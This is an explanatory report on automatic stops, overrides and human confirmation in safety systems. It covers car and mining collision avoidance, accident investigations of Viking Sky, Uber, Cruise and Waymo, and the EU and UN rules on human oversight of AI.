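If speed assistance misreads a limit of 50 as 80, it gives no warning while the driver speeds, and the driver may not notice the error. If it misreads 110 as 50 on a motorway, it bothers the driver at once. If the car braked from 110 to 50 kilometres an hour because of that error, the gap to a following driver who reacted 1.5 seconds later would shrink by 25 metres. Easing off the power slows the car gently and gives its driver time to override the system, so sign-reading errors are a good reason not to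 let speed assistance brake hard.

Repeated wrong prompts also give drivers a reason to switch the system off. Researchers can ask drivers whether they do this, but those who do it once a month and those who do it on every trip may both answer yes. Drivers may also report what they intend to do rather than what they do. The share of kilometres driven with the system on would be more useful, and the car could record it. PARTS has a similar difficulty with lane keeping, which drivers use less than the other features it studied. Its estimates combine how well lane keeping works with how often drivers leave it on, so a low estimate could mean that the technology works poorly or that drivers turn it off because the alert irritates them.

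### Collision avoidance in mines

Mines have some of the same problems, but with much larger machines and fewer members of the public. The Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT), a group of mining companies, sorts the ways of preventing vehicle collisions into nine levels. The first six include road layout, separating people from vehicles, and training. The last three are systems on the machine. Level 7 systems alert the operator that something is near, level 8 systems advise the operator what to do, and level 9 systems intervene.

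A level 7 alert might be "vehicle on your left". Level 8 advice might be "slow down", which corresponds to recommendation-only mode. At level 9 the machine slows or stops without approval, though it often warns first and acts only if the operator doesn't respond in time, as a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) does.

The company that makes the detection device is often not the one that built the truck. ISO 21815-2, an international standard for earth-moving machinery, therefore defines the messages between the device and the truck, including commands to slow down and to stop. When the device commands the truck to slow, the truck's own controller determines how it does so. This division is useful because a loaded truck on a wet ramp may skid if it brakes too hard, and the truck's maker knows more about its brakes than the device's supplier does. The standard does not make detection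 more accurate.

In a mine, slowing a vehicle is often more useful than stopping it. Suppose a haul truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour, takes a second to respond and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs about 42 metres to stop, compared with about 8.5 metres at 15 kilometres an hour. If the system slows the truck when another vehicle comes within 100 metres, it can wait much longer before it has to stop the truck, and many encounters will end without a stop.

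Since December 2022, South African mines have had to fit automatic slowing and braking to diesel-powered vehicles where there is a significant risk of collision. The vehicle must detect people and other vehicles nearby and warn those involved. If nobody acts to prevent the collision, the vehicle must slow to a safe speed and then brake automatically. Asking the operator to confirm would defeat the purpose, because the system is meant for cases where the operator has not responded.

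Many of these systems use radio or magnetic tags rather than a learned model. Workers wear tags, often on the belt or cap lamp, and vehicles also carry them. A receiver estimates the distance to a tag, and fixed rules compare that distance with set zones. Other systems use cameras and a learned model that recognises people and vehicles, sometimes together with radar. The label "AI collision avoidance" can be misleading when a device only measures the distance to a tag.

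Tags and cameras miss different people. A tag works in darkness and dust and can reveal someone around a corner, but the system cannot detect a visitor without a tag or a miner whose battery is flat. A camera can recognise someone without a tag, but not through thick dust or behind a parked loader. They also cause different false stops: a tag may stop a vehicle for a worker in the next tunnel because magnetic fields pass through rock, while a camera may mistake a hanging hose for a person. A mine that can tolerate the extra stops could therefore fit both and let either one stop the vehicle.

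Those stops can reduce production. At one platinum mine, production fell by 13.28% with collision avoidance, equivalent to about 64 minutes of an eight-hour shift if lost operating time explained the whole fall. The figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because it comes from a comparison at one mine, and ore quality, breakdowns and staffing also affect production. Some of the loss may also come from the system working as intended, by slowing vehicles that previously passed too close to people at full speed, rather than from false stops.

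At a single mine, the benefit is harder to measure than the loss. If a mine has one serious collision every two years on average, it has a 61% chance of getting through any given year without one, even if the new system does nothing. It would have to go six years without a collision before the chance of doing so by luck fell to about 5%. By then the mine would probably have changed its roads, vehicles and staff. Combining the records of many mines would give an answer sooner, but only if the mines also recorded how many hours their vehicles ran and whether the system was switched on.

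A mine can learn from the stops much earlier. If it records where and why each one happened, a reviewer can tell whether the vehicles were about to meet or were separated by a wall of rock. If half of the unnecessary stops happen at one bend where a walkway runs beside the haul road, moving the walkway would prevent them without making the system less sensitive to people. That change would be at one of EMESRT's lower levels, where protection does not depend on a tag, a camera or an operator's response.

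## Accident investigations: four ways a stop or a confirmation went wrong

A mine can learn from a log of stops which walkway to move, but the log rarely shows why a particular stop or restart ended in danger. Accident investigators try to find out why by interviewing the people involved and reconstructing events from recordings, sometimes to a fraction of a second. On the cruise ship Viking Sky, fixed rules stopped the engines without a learned model. The other three cases involve automated cars that used learned models to interpret the road.

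### Viking Sky: engines that stopped in a storm

On 23 March 2019, Viking Sky was crossing Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. The ship had four diesel generators to supply electricity for its propellers, but one had been out of service for a week with a broken turbocharger. The timeline comes from the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024).

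| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:02 to 09:04 | Four alarms for a low oil level in generator 4's tank. Each clears within a minute, and the engineers take no further action. |
| 13:17 | The crew logs the heavy-weather checklist, which includes oil levels, as complete. |
| 13:37 | Generator 4's oil pressure falls, and its load moves automatically to generators 1 and 2. |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down. |
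| 13:56 | The engineers restart generator 2. |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down. The ship loses propulsion and steering. |
| 14:12 | The engineers start pumping oil into the tanks. |
| 14:22 | Generator 2 is running and connected again. |
| 14:37 | Both propulsion motors are working, about a ship's length from the rocks. |

Each engine had its own controller, which measured the lubricating oil pressure. As the pressure fell, the controller raised an alarm, then reduced the engine's load, then shut the engine down if the pressure stayed critically low for four seconds. The delay was meant to prevent false stops caused by brief fluctuations. It didn't help here because the tanks held so little oil that the ship's rolling exposed the suction pipe to air. The engine maker, MAN, told the investigators that even a brief exposure can lower the pressure for more than four seconds.

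The engines really were short of oil, so these were not false stops. The rule protected each engine from damage, but its inputs did not include the storm, the nearby shore or the state of the other engines. Having several generators gave little protection because all the tanks were low and the same waves were moving the oil in each. The ship's automatic system for restoring power after a blackout needed a standby generator, and there was none. Under another fixed rule, the stabilisers retracted automatically when the first two shutdowns slowed the ship to below 6 knots, which made it roll more heavily.

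The engineers had received warnings hours earlier, but had learned to distrust them. The level alarms relied on remote gauges that often disagreed with measurements made by hand, and a faulty model of generator 1's tank made every reading 568 litres too low. Nobody had told the crew what the minimum level should be. The alarm limits had also come down over time. Generator 4's limit was 3.0 cubic metres in July 2017, but must have been below 1.9 on the day of the accident, because the gauge showed 1.9 without an alarm.

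The important alarms were also hard to find. About 150 alarms sounded during the morning watch, and the one for an open refrigerator door had the same priority as the one for an engine shutdown. About 1,000 more sounded in the ten seconds after the blackout. The students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues responded more slowly to an aid that often gave false alarms, even though they had only one gauge to check.

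Restarting was difficult too. The engines kept shutting down until they had enough oil. The engineers then had to reset the alarm at the engine, start the engine there and reset the alarm again in the control room. Several attempts failed because they did these steps in the wrong order. They had practised recovering from a blackout, but never without a standby generator. Meanwhile the ship was drifting towards the shore at about 4 knots, fast enough to cover its own length of 228 metres in less than two minutes.

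More oil would probably have prevented the accident. In a simulation with the ship's recorded motion and the tank filled to the highest level MAN recommended, the pipe stayed at least 20 centimetres below the surface. There was also time to act on the pressure alarm at 13:37. The clean-oil pump could move 10 cubic metres an hour, so in the 21 minutes before the blackout it could have delivered about 3.5 cubic metres, more than any one of the tanks held that morning.

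### What an override could have done

The investigators mention no override in their description of the shutdown system, but the ship may still have had one. Some marine engines have a shutdown override, though it is unclear whether using one would have helped Viking Sky.

The case for an override is that the oil supply failed only intermittently. If an engine had kept running through the gaps, the propellers would have kept turning, and even a ruined engine is a small loss compared with a grounded cruise ship. By the earlier comparison, an unwanted stop was far worse here than a failure to stop.

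However, MAN warned that a short exposure to air can severely damage an engine, and a seized engine can't restart when the oil returns. Generator 2's protection system had shut it down twice in the hour before it gave the ship its first power at 14:22. If an override had kept all the engines running until their bearings failed, the engineers might not have been able to restart any of them.

A compromise would have been to override the protection on one engine and let the others stop. One of the smaller generators could supply about 5,000 kilowatts, but the ship's designers had calculated that the ship needed about 8,800 kilowatts to make 6 knots into a gale. So a single small engine would probably not have held the ship against the storm, but it might have slowed the drift and allowed more time for the refilling.

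Requiring an engineer to confirm each shutdown would not have been a good substitute. The messages giving the cause of the first shutdowns appeared about eight seconds after them, and about 50 other alarms registered in between. The chief engineer reached the control room after about six minutes. Without an answer, the engines would have kept running without enough oil, so the confirmation step would have overridden the shutdown of every engine without anyone choosing to. An override for use in storms has to be ready before the emergency, along with a decision about which engine the crew is prepared to lose.

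The crew did work around a different automatic stop later that afternoon. When the propellers came out of the water, the propulsion motors could overspeed and trip. At the captain's request, the chief engineer controlled the motors by hand to prevent this, and an electrician stood by to reset any trip at once. The crew understood the cause of these trips and could prepare a response, which was not the case with the oil shutdowns.

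### Two Norwegian authorities disagree

SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires essential machinery to work while a ship rolls by up to 22.5 degrees and pitches by up to 7.5. At the first shutdown, Viking Sky was rolling by about 10 degrees and pitching by about 1. The shipyard, the classification society Lloyd's Register and the research institute SINTEF Ocean each simulated the oil's movement and found situations within the required angles in which the suction pipe was likely to draw air. The investigators concluded that the tank design did not meet the SOLAS requirement.

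The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates ships under the Norwegian flag, firmly disagrees. It considers the design compliant and attributes the engine failure to the low oil level and to weaknesses in the measures that should have revealed it. It points out that the ships have had no drop in oil pressure or blackout since they began carrying more oil.

That record is good evidence that the extra oil works in ordinary service, but weaker evidence that the ships comply with the rule, because they may not have rolled close to 22.5 degrees since then. The investigators' conclusion can also be disputed, because the rule gives the angles without specifying how quickly or in what pattern the ship should move, and the three simulations used different assumptions. The shipyard also argues that a ship of this size would never reach those angles.

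The two authorities also disagree about the broken generator. The investigators say the ship should not have left Tromsø with only three working generators, because international rules require enough spare capacity to return to port if a fire or flood disables one engine room. The Maritime Authority replies that this had no bearing on the accident, since the fourth tank was also low on oil and a blackout would probably have happened anyway. The investigators accept that this is possible, but say it doesn't excuse sailing without the required reserve. Both agree that the immediate cause was low oil in a rolling ship.

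### Tempe: one second without braking

Viking Sky's protection acted too readily for the circumstances, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, withheld braking. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, to supervise the automated driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

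| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the program classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". |
| 1.2 | The program predicts a collision, and a one-second delay begins. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The car starts to slow gently and sounds an alert. |
| 0.02 | The driver takes hold of the steering wheel. |

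The program could not classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because it did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the program also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". Its test cars had many false alarms, and the delay gave the program time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, before any hard braking. If full braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down only gently, relying on the driver when the least time remained.

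At about 44 miles an hour and with braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. The program predicted the collision at 1.2 seconds, slightly too late to stop. But if the brakes had taken full effect then, the car would have hit her at about 17 miles an hour instead of 39, with roughly a fifth of the energy. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the benefit would have been somewhat smaller.

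The driver could not make up for the delay. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, while the average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed was 2.72 seconds. According to the NTSB, the driver had been looking at a phone and glanced back at the road only about a second before the crash. The board named this distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier stopped putting a second employee in its test cars.

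The car had another safeguard, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with the system on. In 17 of 20 variations the car avoided Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo had an interest in a favourable result, but even a much less favourable one would have been better than the actual impact at 39 miles an hour.

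Slowing down for an unidentified object, as the National Academies recommend, could have helped earlier still. If the car had slowed by 2 metres per second every second while it tried to identify the object, starting 5.2 seconds before impact, it would have been travelling at about 12 metres per second after four seconds. It would then have needed 10 metres to stop and had about 40 metres left before reaching the object. A car that did this would often slow unnecessarily, but slowing gently is a better way to gain time than doing nothing for a second.

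### San Francisco: a car that moved after the collision

A car can also stop correctly and then do harm by moving again. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

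Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical failure. Exponent found that the program had misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane and gets passengers away from traffic. The rule for reaching a safe state therefore worked as designed, but its input was wrong. One of the car's cameras could still see the pedestrian's legs, but the program did not detect that someone was under the car.

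The car lacked an interlock that could keep it in place after a collision unless the program can account for everyone who was near it just before the impact. The program had detected this pedestrian before the collision. When someone who was just in front of a car disappears from view, the car should not treat the road as clear.

Waiting would have done little harm in this case. A stationary taxi on a city street delays traffic and could be hit from behind, but it can use its hazard lights while someone checks, and the following cars are usually slow. On a motorway, the same wait could be deadly. The speed and density of the traffic should therefore affect how long the car waits, and a rule that forbids movement after every collision would be too simple.

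In a contrasting accident in January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had already walked away from the car by herself, so the case doesn't show whether the assistant could have spotted someone underneath it. Cameras aimed at the road may show little of the space below the bumper, and an assistant who relies on them could approve the same dangerous movement.

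After the accident, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after more kinds of collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the car dragging the pedestrian, but Cruise disputed this. Investigators need the complete recordings when a company controls them, because a video that ended at the first stop would have made the car's behaviour look far better than it was.

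### Austin: the wrong answer to a good question

In the three earlier cases, nobody had to approve the machine's action. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which a car sent a question to a person before acting and the person's answer was wrong.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles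 passed the bus, without a collision.

Remote assistance means that a person at a distance gives a driverless car information or advice. The person doesn't steer or brake, and the car's program determines how the car responds to the answer. In this case the program had correctly stopped the car and kept it still while waiting for an answer, which is the right arrangement when a person must confirm that the car can proceed. A slow answer would have delayed the car by a few seconds.

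The weak point was that one wrong answer could be enough to cause a failure. In the earlier calculation for restarting a mixer, a person was in danger only if the camera missed them and the operator also wrongly approved the restart. That protection disappears if the program sends a question because its confidence is low and then uses the answer in place of its own assessment. Suppose a company's cars meet 5,000 stopped school buses a week, send an operator a question for 10% of them, and receive a wrong "No" to 1% of the questions. The cars would then illegally pass five buses a week, even if they made no mistakes of their own.

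An interlock could prevent many of these errors. If the car's camera detects an extended stop arm or flashing red lights, the interlock could keep the car from passing until they are gone, whatever the assistant answers. A false detection would leave the car stopped behind or opposite a parked bus, perhaps until a second person checked, but that is much less serious than driving past children who may be crossing. The interlock would not help if the camera also missed the signals.

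The wording of the question may also have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Inagaki advises that cockpit alerts name the action as well as the condition. Applied here, that would suggest asking "Must the car wait?" and showing a close-up of the stop arms. The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. One guess is that the other cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive.

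Waymo had finished updating its software to deal with school buses on 17 November 2025, about eight weeks before this incident. An update that improves how a car recognises a bus can reduce the number of questions sent to remote assistants, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer from an assistant. A company that changes its software after such incidents therefore also needs to examine the assistants' screens, training and workload. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote assistants.

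As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and still warned, as it had in March, that the information in its account could change. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board is also investigating a similar incident on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

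An early account of the Viking Sky blackout had the immediate cause right but left out the failed warnings. Four days after the blackout, The Maritime Executive's *NMA Viking Sky Engine Failure Caused by Low Oil Pressure* (2019) reported the Maritime Authority's first conclusion that the oil levels had been low but within limits, and that the level alarms had not gone off when the ship began its crossing. The final report, five years later, described the alarms earlier that morning, the lowered limits and the crew's reasons for ignoring the alarms.

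### What one accident can prove

A single well-documented case can show how harm can happen, and it is enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible. The Viking Sky case disproves the claim that shutting down an engine always makes a ship safer, and the Austin case disproves the claim that a car will be safe as long as it stops and asks a person before going on.

A similar loss of propulsion occurred in 2015 on the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in a hurricane, killing all 33 people aboard. According to the Norwegian investigators' summary, the ship's list most likely exposed its oil suction pipe to air, and the propulsion shut down. The oil level was again too low, and the company had given its engineers no guidance on raising it before heavy weather. The two ships had different designs and owners, so the mechanism is a concern for other ships as well.

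We can't tell from either case how often a protective shutdown endangers a ship. Investigators examine a shutdown that nearly wrecked a cruise ship, but they don't examine the thousands that may have saved an engine in harbour or on a calm sea. Even if we knew the number of voyages, one accident would be a poor basis for estimating a rate. When exactly one event occurs, the true expected number could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, at 95% confidence, so the highest plausible rate is more than 200 times the lowest.

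The school bus incidents show how easily people can infer a rate from a count. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars by late January, and that Atlanta's had recorded nine since May 2025. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. He added that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's buses, and said he was confident that Waymo's cars do better.

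To check that claim, we would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. If human drivers commit 10,000 violations in a school year, they commit about 5,000 in half a year, the period in which Waymo's cars committed 23. Waymo's rate would then be lower only if its cars accounted for more than about 0.5% of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. A small fleet's share could easily be above or below that. The five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January show that people also commit this violation, but not whether they do so at a higher rate than Waymo's cars.

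Counts before and after a software update raise the same difficulty. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the update, while Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Most incidents can fall after an update even if they have become less frequent. If there were 20 incidents in the 12 school weeks before the update and 30 in the 30 weeks after, 60% would fall after it, although the weekly rate had dropped by 40%. The later incidents do show that the update did not fix the problem completely.

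For remote assistance, the most useful figure would be the share of questions about school buses that assistants answer wrongly. Waymo could measure it by having a second person review a random sample of its recordings without seeing the first answer. The sample should include enough buses with active signals, because an assistant who always answered "No" would score well if most of the buses were parked.

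## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Regulators often call for human oversight of AI systems, which can mean that a person approves each command, can cancel a command, or takes over after a failure. Approving each command is impractical for a machine that can injure someone within half a second. Human approval can also be mistaken. In Austin, a self-driving car drove past a school bus because a person responded incorrectly to its request for confirmation.

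### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre, published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), mainly covers machine-learning models, including language models, but companies may also apply it to fixed logic.

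The agencies hold people responsible for safety and advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. If a program only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes. If AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies want a person to step in when certain events occur, such as a value crossing a safety threshold or another sensor giving a conflicting reading. On the mixer, a program might vary the speed between 150 and 250 rpm by itself and need an operator's approval to go higher, so the operator would not have to approve every command.

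Their reasons for limiting AI control are safety and latency, the delay before a system responds. Human approval may improve safety, but it would lengthen a delay like the one Vyas and Mercangöz measured in their language model. The advice suits slow equipment such as the Korean air-handling plant. But if a command to stop the mixer had to wait for approval, a worker at the hatch could be injured during the delay.

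The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false answers. They also say language models typically run on a company's business network, while smaller predictive models run closer to the machines. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, let language models write values directly to a PLC. The agencies' advice doesn't rule out using a model to turn an operator's sentence into a speed command, if an interlock then determines whether the machine may run at that speed. Both the advice and the results of Taukoor and colleagues are reasons not to let the model make that decision.

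CISA and its partners also prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. This protects the plant from attackers, but it also means the system can't send a stop command and can only make recommendations. Google's cloud-based cooling program needed a connection in both directions. A plant that wants both this protection and automatic stops could run the model on a computer inside its own network.

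Every process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and companies should set performance limits that trigger the switch. They should also add the AI system's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the system.

Manual operation is a useful fallback only if staff can still do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills and overlook hazards that the AI misses. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear, and to respond when it is wrong. They don't specify how often staff should practise. The blackout on Viking Sky showed that the content of a drill matters as well as its frequency.

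### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the agencies' advice. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's rule on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. Makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

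These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a camera system that stops a mixer without human approval can comply. It requires prior confirmation only for actions based on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where a few minutes' delay seldom injures anyone. Two competent people must separately confirm the match, with exceptions for some police and border work.

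The stop button must bring "the system" to a halt in a safe state, and "the system" here means the AI system. If an operator stops the program that monitors a mixer's hatch and the blades keep turning, the mixer has lost a safeguard. The designer therefore has to make sure that the blades stop too, or that another device takes over the monitoring. On a ship in a storm, however, the engines may have to keep running after the crew has switched off the program.

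Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. AESIA (2025) considers human intervention in every decision often impossible or undesirable. It distinguishes such intervention from the ability to monitor and intervene during operation, and from the power to decide when to use the system at all. The agency expects more checks and governance when people can exercise less oversight. For the mixer's automatic stop, this would mean better evidence about missed stops instead of an approval button.

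Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts this duty mainly on the makers of AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context, which also cause the bias. Olson's example of pilots overlooking an error among similar-looking numbers supports this criticism, because knowing about automation bias would not have made the numbers easier to tell apart.

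Compliance is also hard to test. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether people understand a system's limits well enough. An inspector can easily check that a mixer has a stop button. But to find out whether operators press it in time, the inspector would have to stage hazards, and most plants have too few operators for a precise result.

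### When an AI component counts as a safety component

Under European Union law, an AI component of a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and that type of product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

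A component can now qualify because it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The mixer's camera qualifies because of its intended purpose. Intenseye presents its product as an addition to physical guards, but that would not change this, since the product is still meant to prevent injuries.

The Omnibus excludes from the definition systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks, such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. A program that saves energy by adjusting the temperature in a shop would normally be excluded. But the exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. A language model sold as a convenient way to set the mixer's speed would therefore not be excluded if it could leave out a minus sign and speed up the blades beside a worker.

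The rules are less clear about property. The definition covers dangers to property, but the rule that limits the exclusion mentions only health and safety. Lawyers could therefore disagree about a cooling program whose failure would ruin computers without hurting anyone.

The definition also gives makers a reason to add separate safeguards. If an interlock prevents every wrong speed command from harming anyone, the maker can argue that the language model is not a safety component. That argument depends on the interlock working, and the mixer's interlock might not catch the missing minus sign.

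### How the Omnibus changed the rules for machinery

Under the original AI Act, Article 14 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union has now moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few parts of the Act apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the law on the safety of machines sold in the EU. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, risk management and accuracy.

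The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of an older directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

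The uses in the second row include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 still applies directly to these uses, so a learned program that protects a city's water supply could be subject to it eight months before the machinery requirements are due to apply.

Under the AI Act, a maker that sold a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same model until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies therefore do not have to replace working equipment at once, but older designs may remain on sale long after the requirements start to apply.

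EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that deals with occupational risks in Europe, says the change moves the obligations without abolishing them. The result will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months, the new Machinery Regulation will apply to machines, but its detailed AI requirements may not yet be in place. Its general safety requirements will apply throughout, and makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own.

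### Learned safety functions in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) already requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies when such systems are built into a machine to perform safety functions.

This wording clearly fits a camera program that keeps learning at the customer's site. It fits less well if the maker trained the network once and then froze it, as is common for networks that detect people. A frozen network's errors can be just as dangerous, but if the network doesn't count as self-evolving, the machine may not need an outside assessment on that ground, and its AI component might then not be classed as high-risk.

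The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. For the mixer, a range check would help keep the machine within its defined task, and the safety layer's log could supply part of the required record.

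The regulation comes closer to requiring human confirmation for starting a machine than for stopping one, which needs no comparable approval. As a rule, a machine may start, restart or significantly change its operating conditions only when someone deliberately operates a control. In automatic mode, it may do these things by itself if this creates no hazard. A fenced robot can therefore resume work by itself, but a mixer that might have someone in its tub should wait for a person to restart it.

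### Manoeuvres that a driver confirms

Carmakers follow separate rules. One of them, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver remains responsible. It distinguishes driver-confirmed manoeuvres, in which the system proposes an action such as a lane change and waits for approval, from system-initiated manoeuvres, which the system begins by itself.

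A change of path counts as a manoeuvre only if it takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Braking within the lane doesn't count, so these categories never require a driver to approve a stop. Drivers are mainly asked to confirm actions that can safely wait. If a driver ignores a proposed lane change, the car normally stays in its lane, and it can brake if a lorry is blocking the way.

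A system-initiated manoeuvre is similar to action with veto. The driver can intervene at any time with the brakes, accelerator, steering or gear control, and a lane change starts with the indicators, so an attentive driver gets some warning before the car moves sideways.

The regulation also requires the system to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, whether their eyes are on the road, or both. The system warns the driver if they seem disengaged and stops the car if they still don't respond. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

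A later set of amendments, the 01 series, allows system-initiated manoeuvres and lets some systems skip requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary in a database of vehicle rules. UNECE's World Forum, which votes on these rules, has adopted that series. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Forum also adopted a proposal that removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres because nobody had yet proposed how to approve them. The removal probably applied to the original version of the regulation, which remains in use alongside the 01 series, so the two decisions probably don't conflict.

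A proposed 02 series of amendments would allow more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that UNECE's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. Norway had reservations because these changes could make the systems too similar to fully automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and did not correct safety defects. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but not whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough.

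A further proposal in April 2026 would have let systems omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). China objected that the concept did not fit its classification of roads, and Norway asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party amended the proposal and sent it to a vote in November.

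The regulation treats a collision as imminent if avoiding it would require braking at 5 metres per second squared or more. At 130 kilometres an hour, a driver approaching a stationary car reaches that point about 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds, away from it. If the system fails to detect the car and the driver takes the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, only about 32 metres are left. A driver who then brakes at 8 metres per second squared would still hit the car at about 100 kilometres an hour. A driver who is watching the road should react sooner, so letting drivers take their hands off the wheel makes it more important to check where they are looking.

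### Standards for functional safety and AI

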